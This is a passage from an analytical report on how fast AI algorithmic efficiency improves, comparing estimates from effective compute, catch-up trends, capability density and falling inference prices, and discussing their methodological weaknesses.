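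Whitfill and colleagues treated the horizon as a function of effective compute, A × C, where C is now training compute and A is the efficiency of the methods. The growth rate of the horizon is then the growth rate of effective compute multiplied by an elasticity, ε, which is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1%. Rearranging this gives the growth rate of efficiency:

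growth of A = (growth of horizon / ε) − growth of C

Whitfill and colleagues estimated ε from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A team member ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR normally would, and the team inferred the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores. Meta had trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had fewer tokens per parameter. To correct for this, the team used the Chinchilla formula to replace each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss. They estimated ε at about 0.454, which means that doubling compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%.

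To illustrate the calculation with round numbers, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 log units a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives growth in effective compute of 2.62 log units a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, or 1.39 log units, then methods account for the remaining 1.23, a factor of about 3.4. The published estimate, based on the models that had both a horizon and a compute figure, is 1.265 log units, or 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

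This estimate depends on ε as heavily as the previous one depends on k. In the same round-number example, lowering ε from 0.454 to 0.40 raises the yearly gain from 3.4 to about 4.9. Whitfill and colleagues warned that two model families might not represent the rest, and they saw some signs that ε falls as models get larger. If it does, the best models had a lower ε than the openly released ones in the sample, and the true gain was higher.

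The agreement between this figure and the sixfold one is weaker evidence than it appears, because both calculations use Llama 3.1 to estimate the return to compute and take training compute from Epoch AI's database. The two measures of capability are also closely related, since capability on the Rosetta Stone scale explains about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon.

### Ho's survey and his guess of tenfold

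Anson Ho, who also led the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the published estimates in a February 2026 article for Epoch AI. His best guess was that efficiency improves about tenfold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% credible interval of 2 to 50 times. He based this on his own judgment and did not use a formula to combine the studies.

The error bars on the estimates Ho reviewed run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. He attributed this wide range mainly to poor data, since few models have both known training compute and a score on a measure that lasts for years. He thought the estimates might also overstate progress if developers improve most at whatever benchmarks measure, but he expected this effect to be fairly small.

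The size of the improvement these estimates imply is another reason to doubt them. At tenfold a year, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which was released at the end of 2024. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and differs from GPT-2 in several other ways, but Ho doubted that changes in architecture could explain a millionfold gain. He thought better training data explained much of the improvement, along with methods whose advantage grows with scale.

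Ho also cited a simpler comparison as evidence of rapid progress. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculated that algorithmic efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year, based on how MMLU scores increased with compute in OpenAI's earlier models. The comparison covers only one pair of models on one test, and post-training probably contributed to gpt-oss-20b's score because it is a reasoning model.

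MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher figure, but it measures catch-up progress because it tracks the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. The threefold to sixtyfold range in *The Closing Window* combines that figure with those from the 2024 study and Ho's survey.

### Estimates published later in 2026

Later publications have mostly reused these numbers. In October 2026 Tadepalli combined four earlier estimates into a central figure of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. He focused mainly on the computation needed to run a model, and used studies of training, including the 2024 study and one on computer vision, as supporting evidence. His figure is therefore neither a new measurement nor specific to the period after 2022. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026,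 shows the ECI frontier rising by 14 points a year but has no figure for algorithmic efficiency.

Some newer evidence suggests slower progress. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected results for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they used earlier models to fit a curve estimating the score that the better models reach at a given amount of pre-training compute, then checked whether the curve held for later models. It did on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of later models below the curve differed from the expected share by less than 2%. In mathematical reasoning, later models kept scoring above the curve.

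If efficiency had improved sixfold a year on every kind of task, later models should have risen above the other curves too. The results do not convert directly into a yearly factor, and a curve that flattens near the maximum score can hide large savings in compute. But they suggest that gains since 2022 have been uneven across tasks, and that an average over many benchmarks depends on how many of them test mathematics. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also points to slower progress, since the 7.5-fold gain it attributes to methods shared across the industry is a total over several years.

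### Why the higher figures are not yet evidence of a speed-up

The threefold estimate for the period before 2022 is based on text prediction, while the sixfold and tenfold estimates for the period afterwards are based on benchmark performance, so the difference may not reflect an acceleration. A method that helps a model answer questions more than it helps the model predict text would raise the benchmark estimates more than the text-prediction estimate, even if researchers were discovering such methods at a constant rate.

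Post-training widens the gap because it raises benchmark scores but is mostly missing from the compute figures. Developers publish little about how much compute it takes. When reasoning training improves a model and the compute it used isn't counted, the calculation treats the whole improvement as a gain in efficiency. The 2024 study left out post-training altogether, whereas Ho tried to allow for it in the tenfold guess, which is another reason not to compare that guess directly with the older estimate.

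The studies also cover different models. The 2024 study estimated an average rate for models in published research, most of them far from the frontier, while the sixfold figure describes the most capable models at each date. If the leading laboratories have always improved faster than the rest of the field, the sixfold figure would be higher even if progress had not sped up.

Even without these differences, the intervals overlap almost completely. Epoch AI gives 1.5 to 64 for the 2024 study, and the range for the Rosetta Stone estimate is 1 to 50. The choice of method also changes the estimate by more than the supposed acceleration does. Estimating k from all models together reduces the sixfold gain to 2.7-fold, slightly slower than the rate before 2022. The estimate from time horizons cannot show whether progress accelerated, because its data run from 2019 to 2025 and give one average for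 the whole period.

A fair test would apply one measure to models from both periods. The Rosetta Stone scale is limited for this purpose because its main analysis starts in 2023, as a commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* also noted. Ho, Denain and colleagues extended it back to 2019, but this added only about 100 scores from a handful of models. Average progress over the longer period was 0.42 units a year, compared with 0.55 from 2023 onward. Both this difference and the jump they found in April 2024 are in overall capability, so faster growth in compute could explain them. Ho thinks efficiency gains may have sped up with the rise of post-training, but he is unsure how fast they were before it.

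## How fast the compute and size needed to match an earlier model fall

Catch-up progress is easier to measure than progress at the frontier because it requires only release dates, test scores and training compute, not an estimate of the return to compute. Estimates of catch-up progress are higher than those for the frontier, at about 60-fold a year in the best-known case, but they depend heavily on which models start each trend.

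### A line through the most efficient models

Catch-up studies use the "lines on a graph" method. The researcher picks a level of capability, such as a score of 20 on some test, and lists the models that reached it in order of release. The researcher keeps only the models that used less training compute than every earlier one, plots their compute on a logarithmic scale against release date, and fits a straight line. If the line falls by s orders of magnitude a year, efficiency improves by a factor of 10^s a year.

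Aaron Scher of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, applied this method in December 2025 to models released from 2023 to 2025. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and dropped the least certain figures. For capability he used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks compiled by a company that tests models. He fitted a separate line at every fifth point on the index:

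| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period covered | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16-fold |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70-fold |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11-fold |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9-fold |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210-fold |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17-fold |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26-fold |
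| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16-fold |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000-fold |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2-fold |
| 55 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11-fold |
| 60 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6-fold |

A simple average of these factors would be about 2,500, almost all of it due to the score of 45. Scher instead averaged the slopes, using weights he chose by judgment and ignoring scores of 50 and above. He got 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. The median slope gives 16-fold a year.

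Excluding the score of 45 lowers the weighted mean of the slopes from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The line for that score covers less than seven months and starts with xAI's Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with roughly a tenth as much, and Scher acknowledged that methods had not improved tenfold in a week.

The line for a score of 20 looks more trustworthy because it has eight models over 28 months and starts with GPT-4, which scored 21.5, just above that level. But its slope still depends on where it starts. When Scher kept only the models with the most reliable compute figures, GPT-4 dropped out, the line started in July 2024, and the yearly gain rose from 9-fold to 40-fold.

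The lines for lower scores have a different problem. GPT-4 is also the first model in the data to pass scores of 5, 10 and 15, because the weaker models before it lack either a score or a compute figure. Those lines therefore start with a model that far exceeded those scores and probably used much more compute than they required.

Scher tested the effect of individual models by removing them one at a time. At a score of 30, the estimate stayed between about 14-fold and 26-fold. At a score of 10, where the line is based on only three models, it ranged from 1.15-fold to about ten-million-fold.

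Errors in the compute figures can also distort the estimate, because the method selects the models that appear to have used the least compute. Underestimating one model's compute can change the trend, while overestimating it usually has no effect unless the model was the first to reach its performance level. An early version of the analysis gave a fall in the compute needed of about 200-fold a year because Epoch AI's database had wrong figures for a couple of models, which Scher then corrected.

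Taking other studies into account, Scher guessed that catch-up progress was about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold, and that it would continue at that rate for another year. He did not adopt either headline figure as his own estimate.

### The dispute over the starting points

In the discussion that followed, one critic argued that the result was due to Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Many people believe that the developers of these models used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, a later model could easily beat them without being especially efficient. The critic wanted one estimate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

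When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but still considered the drop in the mean large for two data points and preferred the median. Scher could not produce the separate estimates because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute. For example, OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly with less compute, but Scher had no good compute figure for it.

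The critic also thought that the scores exaggerated progress. Developers increasingly train models to do well on well-known benchmarks, and test questions leak into the training text over time. The choice of benchmarks adds to this, because many of the ten tests in the index are recent and involve using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Scher accepted that this puts older models at a disadvantage, but argued that a measure of progress should reflect the tasks people now care about.

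Another disagreement was over the compute used to run the models. Reasoning models can reach a score with less training but more computation per question. One of Scher's own checks shows how large this effect can be. He compared two models from Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart:

| | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-A3B (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
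| Tokens written to complete the index | 8.5 million | about 60 million |
| Approximate cost of those tokens | $3.40 | $38 |

The newer model was more capable and took 11 times less compute to train, equivalent to an efficiency gain of almost 50-fold a year. But it cost about 11 times as much to run on the same tests. Longer answers do not explain the whole gain, since the two models were already close in capability before post-training.

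Scher thought running costs mattered little for the dangers that concerned him, because a harmful task would be cheap to complete. The critic replied that running costs do matter for the economically useful work that models can only just do now. If "catching up" means reaching the same result at the same total cost, the training figures overstate progress. The critic still agreed that catch-up progress was faster than threefold a year.

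### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and the critic each made a forecast that later models could test. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had reached a score of 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. They predicted the least training compute with which any model would reach 65 by 29 September 2026:

| | Central forecast | 80% interval | Fall in one year |
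|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20-fold |
| Critic | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 | 13-fold |

The forecasts were close, although the critic expected this target to overstate true catch-up progress. For both, a fall of only fourfold would be within, or almost within, the expected range.

The date has passed, but the outcome is unclear. Artificial Analysis has revised the index since the forecasts, so a score of 65 on a later version is not equivalent to 65 on the 2025 version. Testing the forecasts properly would require a 2026 model with known training compute and a score on the 2025 version. Epoch AI lists its research on the subject in *AI software progress*, and none of the items added after February 2026 appears to be a new catch-up estimate.

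### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Comparing two models from the same company avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI did this when it compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, as described in the previous section. Its comparison starts from equal compute, whereas Scher's lines start from equal capability, but it also gives a yearly gain, of two- to fivefold.

Over the five years between the models, that compounds to a gain of about 30-fold to 3,000-fold. Part of this gain came from using fewer parameters for each token. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters for every token, while gpt-oss-20b, according to OpenAI, uses only 3.6 billion of its 20.9 billion. The newer model could therefore process almost 50 times as much text with the same compute.

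This rate is well below Scher's, but the two do not directly conflict. The comparison covers five years, more than two of them before ChatGPT, and MMLU depends heavily on factual knowledge. It also starts from a frontier OpenAI model rather than one known for wasting compute.

### Capability per parameter

Another measure of catch-up is how small a model can be and still match an earlier one. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses "capability density", the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to match a given model, divided by the number the given model actually has. A 4-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

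To find the size of the equivalent reference model, Xiao and colleagues trained small models, from 5 million to 800 million parameters, on different amounts of text. They fitted a scaling law to the loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions, including the reasoning steps. A second curve, fitted with the help of larger models, converts that loss into a benchmark score. They then worked backwards from a model's score to a loss, and from that loss to the size a reference model trained on one trillion tokens would need.

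The study measured the density of 29 openly released base models, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, which is roughly a 12-fold increase a year. Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while the best models of 2024 reached about 3. MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with 35% of the parameters. A later version of the study, described in Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, covered 51 models up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months.

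A model can become smaller without needing less compute to train, so these rates measure something different from the rates for training compute, even though they sound similar. Developers can make up for fewer parameters by training on more text, and Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the increase in density to larger and better training sets. Llama 1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

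By the fitted Chinchilla scaling law, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens could reach the same loss as the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. It would be one-seventh the size, but training it would take about 50% more compute. Density would rise sevenfold with no improvement in methods, because the calculation always assumes that the reference model was trained on one trillion tokens.

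The study has other weaknesses. The team that proposed the law also builds the MiniCPM models, some of which are among the densest in the data. Xiao and colleagues note that many developers now include material similar to benchmark questions in pre-training. This would inflate density, and the team could not correct for it.

### What small models can and cannot match

Small models have caught up quickly on tests of reasoning. By July 2025, EXAONE 4.0, with only 1.2 billion parameters, had scored at least 25 on Scher's index, higher than GPT-4's score from 28 months earlier. The critic could not explain this result. Few people would consider such a small model a general replacement for GPT-4, which suggests that the index misses some of what made GPT-4 useful.

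OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, is a less extreme case. In Artificial Analysis tests quoted by Willison (2025), it beat o3-mini, released about six months earlier, but not o4-mini or o3. It can run on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller gpt-oss-20b can run on a consumer graphics card. The larger model did not depend on unusually long answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that it completed the index with half as many tokens as o3 and a quarter as many as o4-mini at its high setting.

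Factual knowledge has not become more compact in the same way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on obscure facts that they could not infer from other knowledge, such as the founding year of a little-known institution or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Earlier experiments suggest that a model can store about two to four bits of factual information per parameter. A founding year takes about nine bits, and better training cannot remove the need to store them.

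Across 100 open models with known release dates, accuracy on factual questions at a given model size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, statistically indistinguishable from no change. Li calculated that it would have risen by 1.29 points a month if the densing law applied to facts. Over two years, the gain would be about 3 points at the measured rate and 31 at the predicted one. The questions were chosen to test the knowledge that is hardest to compress, so the result is compatible with faster progress in reasoning. A small model can therefore match an older, larger one on many benchmarks and still store much less factual knowledge.

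This limit applies more to size than to training compute. Li found that factual recall in mixture-of-experts models depends more on the total number of parameters than on the number active for each token. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so a developer can add parameters to store more facts without increasing training compute in proportion.

### Why catching up is faster than moving ahead

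A company trying to match another company's model knows that the goal is achievable, can train on that model's outputs, and may know some of the methods used to build it. The company that gets there first also has less reason to save compute, since being first may be worth more to it than using less compute.

If the first model to reach a given level used more compute than necessary, later progress looks faster, especially over short periods. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed fourfold each year, and that the first model used five times as much as the best methods of the day required. An efficient model one year later would need 20 times less compute than the first. After three years it would need 320 times less, which averages only about sevenfold a year because the fivefold reduction from removing waste happens only once. This may be why the most extreme factor in Scher's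 data, at a score of 45, comes from a period of less than seven months.

Catch-up may not always be faster. If extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns at the frontier, a new method could save the leader more compute than it saves a follower aiming at an easier target. Scher raised this possibility but was unsure how strongly returns diminish on benchmarks rather than text prediction.

For some policies, the catch-up rate is the one that matters. *The Closing Window* examines a ban on training runs above a set amount of compute, a limit that would have to be lowered as dangerous capabilities took less compute to reach. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls 1,000-fold in a little over six years. At 16-fold a year this takes two and a half years, and at 60-fold about 20 months.

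### The missing series before 2022

Scher's data start in March 2023, so they cannot show whether catch-up became faster after ChatGPT. Extending them back would not help much, because GPT-3.5 Turbo, from November 2022, scored only 8.3 on the index, and most earlier models would be too close to zero to compare. Older benchmarks are too easy for recent models. Epoch AI notes that on most tests where GPT-3 achieved a meaningful score, scores were nearly at their maximum before GPT-5 came out. OpenAI's o3, for instance, scored 93% on MMLU.

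The closest earlier equivalent comes from Ho and colleagues, who fitted lines to models that matched GPT-2, Gopher and Megatron-LM at text prediction. The compute required fell by between 1.7-fold and fourfold a year. This is much slower than Scher's median of 16-fold, but the two are again hard to compare because Scher's estimate uses benchmarks.

The one direct comparison for model size comes from Xiao and colleagues, who used MMLU to estimate the density of models released since GPT-3 in 2020 and fitted separate trends before and after ChatGPT. Density doubled every 144 days before ChatGPT and every 95 days afterwards, a 50% higher growth rate. Xiao and colleagues attributed the change to greater investment and to the release of good open models that researchers could study on modest hardware.

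The evidence for this acceleration is weak. Xiao and colleagues give no margin of error for either trend, and they say elsewhere that most open models before Llama could not score meaningfully on their benchmarks. When scores are close to random guessing, a small difference in score changes the estimated size a lot, so the earlier trend is hard to estimate. Developers also began training small models on far more text in these years. That alone would have made density rise faster, even if the compute needed to train a model of a given capability had kept falling at the old rate.

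## How much of the falling price of a given capability is due to algorithms

The price of using a model is public, whereas its training compute is often secret. Prices for a fixed level of capability have fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, much faster than most estimates of algorithmic progress. But sellers can also cut prices by accepting smaller profits, so competition distorts price more directly than it distorts any other measure of efficiency. The most careful estimate, which tries to remove the effects of hardware and profit, is that algorithms account for about a threefold fall in price each year.

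### What a price contains

Sellers charge by the token, usually with one price for the text a customer sends and a higher one for the text the model writes. The price of a task is roughly the product of four things:

price of a task = tokens used × active parameters × cost per parameter × markup

According to Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues in *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, the price of a token depends most on the number of active parameters (those used for each token), because arithmetic and memory traffic both grow in proportion to that number. Smaller models and mixture-of-experts designs reduce it.

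Cost per parameter depends on the chips and on how efficiently the seller uses them. For example, a seller can process many customers' requests together, or have a small model draft several tokens that the large model then checks all at once. DeepSeek's more efficient attention and cache methods also lower this cost. The markup is the ratio of price to running cost, and it covers profit and whatever training costs the seller hopes to recover.

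The price of a model can fall sharply while the model stays the same. In Epoch AI's price data, GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $20 in September 2022, with the same benchmark score. Cheaper hardware, more efficient operation or a smaller markup could explain the cut, but the price alone is not enough to tell which.

### The fall in price per token

Epoch AI applied the "lines on a graph" method to prices, tracking the lowest price at which a customer could get a fixed score on each of six benchmarks. Four of the trends show how much the results vary:

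| Model to match | Benchmark | Period | First and last price per million tokens | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MMLU | March 2023 to October 2024 | $2.00 to $0.07 | 9-fold |
| GPT-4 | MMLU | March 2023 to February 2025 | $37.50 to $0.18 | 16-fold |
| GPT-4 | GPQA Diamond | March 2023 to December 2024 | $37.50 to $0.12 | 40-fold |
| GPT-4o | GPQA Diamond | May to December 2024 | $7.50 to $0.12 | 900-fold |

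GPQA Diamond is a set of PhD-level science questions. The yearly figures come from lines fitted to the prices. By this method, the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell 40-fold a year, compared with 27-fold when calculated from only the first and last prices.

Across all 21 trends, the median fall is about 50-fold a year. The five trends that start with a 2024 model all show falls of about 180-fold or more a year, but none covers more than nine months. The 900-fold annual figure is based on four models over seven months, during which the price fell 62-fold. Epoch AI warns that the fastest drops are recent and may not continue.

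### The fall in price per task

A price per token can mislead when newer models write far more tokens to answer the same question. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman that also counts the tokens. It found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* found a halving time of roughly two months on programming tests, which would be about 64-fold a year.

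The price decline that Emberson and Roodman measured is fastest just after a model first reaches a given level of performance. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives average rates of decline of 66% a quarter at that point and 32% a quarter two years later, or about 75-fold and 5-fold a year.

One possible explanation is that the first company to offer a capability can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Emberson and Roodman suggested this but did not test it. Distillation and the removal of early waste could produce the same pattern. If the premium is the main cause, the later rate is a better guide to technical progress than the 13-fold average.

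### Removing hardware and margins

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate these causes. They combined archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on software problems. For each benchmark they fitted this formula:

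log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The price here is the cost of running the whole benchmark. The logit of a score s, ln(s/(1 − s)), accounts for scores flattening out near 0% and 100%. β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score.

The main analysis used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, since a customer looking for value would choose among these. For these models, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on the mathematics test. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but it came from 13 data points, and its 90% interval (0.7 to 32) includes the possibility that the price did not fall.

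To remove the effect of changes in markup, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the fit with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A company that hosts such a model has no training costs to recover and competes with others hosting the same model, so its price should stay close to its running cost. For open models, the yearly fall in price was 4.6-fold on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the mathematics test. Dividing by the fall in hardware costs, which they estimated at 30% a year (a factor of 1.43), left yearly falls of 3.2-fold and 3.3-fold for algorithms.

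The same figures can be used to split a fall in price by cause. Suppose a batch of mathematics questions costs $100 to answer at a given standard and, at the measured rate of decline, $8.60 a year later. Cheaper hardware alone would bring the price down to $70, and better algorithms would reduce that to about $21. The remaining fall, from $21 to $8.60, is the difference between the trends for all models and for open models, which the method attributes to shrinking margins.

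| Part of the yearly fall | GPQA Diamond | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4-fold (21%) | 1.4-fold (15%) |
| Margins | 1.2-fold (9%) | 2.5-fold (37%) |
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold (70%) | 3.3-fold (48%) |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The percentages are shares on a logarithmic scale, so that they add up. By this method, algorithms account for between 50% and 70% of the fall in price. The split is rough, because the 90% intervals for algorithms are 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on the mathematics test. The estimates for all models and for open models also overlap too much to establish that margins shrank.

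The hardware step may also be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues took it from an Epoch AI analysis whose title gives a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar. Using that factor of 1.3 would raise the GPQA Diamond result from 3.2 to 3.5.

### Whether open models remove the effects of competition

The restriction to open models works if hosts' markups stay constant, even if they are not zero. If a host always charges 30% more than its costs, its prices fall at the same rate as its costs. The method fails if markups shrink as more hosts enter the market, because it then counts the lost profit as algorithmic progress.

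These prices appear to depend on who is competing. In their earlier analysis, Gundlach and colleagues noticed that hosts charged very different prices for the same open model, and that the model's creator often charged much more than others. They used the lowest price to limit the problem. But in *The Price of Progress*, they report that the lowest price of some models rose over time, generally because a cheap host had stopped offering them. They excluded these increases from their data.

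The price of an open model can also change while the model stays the same. In Epoch AI's data, the price of Meta's Llama 2-7B fell from $0.20 to $0.13 per million tokens between December 2023 and April 2024. Hosts may have learned to run it more efficiently or accepted less profit.

A commenter on the earlier analysis raised two further problems. Hosts may set prices for customers who want fast replies, so slower service could cost less to provide than the price suggests. Small hosts may keep prices above cost to signal quality, or to attract customers who might also buy more profitable services. The researchers agreed with the first point and knew of no measurements that would settle the second.

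The choice of models affects the result at least as much as competition does. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model instead of only those with the best combination of price and score, the hardware-adjusted factor on GPQA Diamond dropped from 3.2 to 0.85. The price of a given score still fell about 1.2-fold a year, but cheaper hardware alone would have lowered it more. The researchers argue that many developers aim for speed or skills that the benchmark does not test. That is reasonable, but the narrower selection favours a downward trend because it includes a new model only if, compared with each earlier one, it is cheaper or scores higher.

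The earlier analysis, which measured quality with MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), was similarly sensitive to the estimation method. For open models, prices fell about 3- to 4-fold a year in a regression on all models with mid-range scores, but about 12-fold a year when tracking only the cheapest models within bands of similar scores.

Outside evidence does not clearly support Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of threefold a year. They compare it with a study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency from 2023 to 2025 with hardware held constant. If that gain took two years, it is only about 1.8-fold a year.

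### Cheaper to run is different from cheaper to train

The remaining threefold matches the 2024 estimate for training, and Tadepalli treats the two as agreeing. But the first figure is about the compute needed to run a model, and training a smaller model on more text reduces that compute while increasing the compute needed for training. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Prices can therefore fall because training runs have grown, even if methods haven't changed.

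In the price studies, as in the training studies, "algorithms" includes better training data and distillation. It also includes ways of running a model that don't affect training, such as quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits. Quantization saves memory and money without reducing the number of operations.

### The rising cost of the best performance

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of a fixed level of performance fell. In their example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the cost of the best score rises tenfold.

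On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast when the cost of running the benchmark was held constant, so some of the apparent progress came from spending more. Holding cost constant made much less difference for mathematics and software, possibly because reinforcement learning improved those skills without directly raising the cost of running the models.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about the economics of AI, argues that forecasts based on the length of tasks models can complete leave out the cost of doing the work. Over seven years, the number of parameters grew 4,000-fold and the number of tokens generated per task about 100,000-fold. Epoch AI replies in *How persistent is the inference cost burden* that the cost of completing a task may not stay high for long, because the price of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly. Both can be true, since Ord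 describes costs at the frontier and Epoch AI describes how the price of a capability changes after a model first reaches it.

### A price index with much slower falls

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much smaller decline. He estimated that the price per token of a given capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026. He matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale fitted to benchmark scores. Other ways of handling errors in that scale gave yearly falls of 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold.

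If prices followed costs, the 1.43-fold yearly improvement in hardware would explain most of this decline and leave less than 1.2-fold for algorithms. But Zhu warns that list prices may be far from cost in a market with subsidies and strategic pricing. His data give some support for this, since the listed price of a model already on sale fell by only 7% a year, much more slowly than the cost of hardware.

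Almost all of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price. This suggests that sellers rarely competed by cutting the list prices of existing models, although they may have accepted lower margins on new ones. February and September 2025 together account for half of the decline. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data in February, and small versions of GPT-5 in September. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

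Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, while Gundlach and colleagues followed the models with the best combination of price and score. This difference explains only part of the gap, because the prices of the cheapest models above two capability thresholds in Zhu's data also fell by only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year. The period and the choice of models also matter. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, prices fell 7-fold a year, or 22-fold when Zhu gave more weight to the most-used models.

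Zhu could not establish whether the price of a completed task rose or fell. One version of the index rose from April 2025, another rose from September 2025, and a third fell from March 2026, but the intervals for all three changes include zero. Each model's token use was measured only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to assume it had been the same in earlier months. He withdrew the result for completed tasks from the paper's first version.

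### Price wars and what sellers say about them

Chinese technology companies were already fighting a price war in 2024. *New AI Battle Adopts Old Price War Strategy* (Jiang and Le, 2024) described it as a way for large companies to keep start-ups at bay. Prices set for that purpose are weak evidence of costs.

American companies followed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. *À performance égale, le coût de l'IA chute plus vite* attributes falling token prices that September to stronger competition, cheap open models from China and strategic price cuts, but also to lower production costs. Zhu's index ends in July, so it misses most of this episode.

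OpenAI launched the GPT-5.6 family in July, with the smallest model, Luna, priced at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). When it later lowered prices, OpenAI said there was "no change in intelligence" and attributed the cuts to efficiency improvements in the model, the software that runs it and the software that manages its tasks, Latent Space reported.

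This explanation is plausible, but a company that was only accepting less profit could give the same one. Checking it would require knowing how much the same model cost to serve before and after the price cut, and companies generally do not publish those figures.

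## Better training data and distillation as sources of measured gains

Ho's guess of tenfold yearly progress implies a millionfold gain in efficiency over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which is hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. Even threefold yearly progress would imply a gain of about 700 times. In his survey for Epoch AI, Ho considers two explanations, better training data and methods that save more compute in larger runs, and gives more weight to data.

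### How better text reduces training compute

A model that learns as much from half the tokens needs half the training compute, even if its design stays the same, and efficiency studies count this as a twofold gain. Developers have several ways to increase how much a model learns from each token.

One way to improve training data is to remove text that teaches little. *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes how this filtering changed. OpenWebText, from 2019, contains about 9 billion tokens of deduplicated text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb, from 2025, contains text from scrapes of the whole web, selected using a classifier trained to predict which pages would improve a model's performance.

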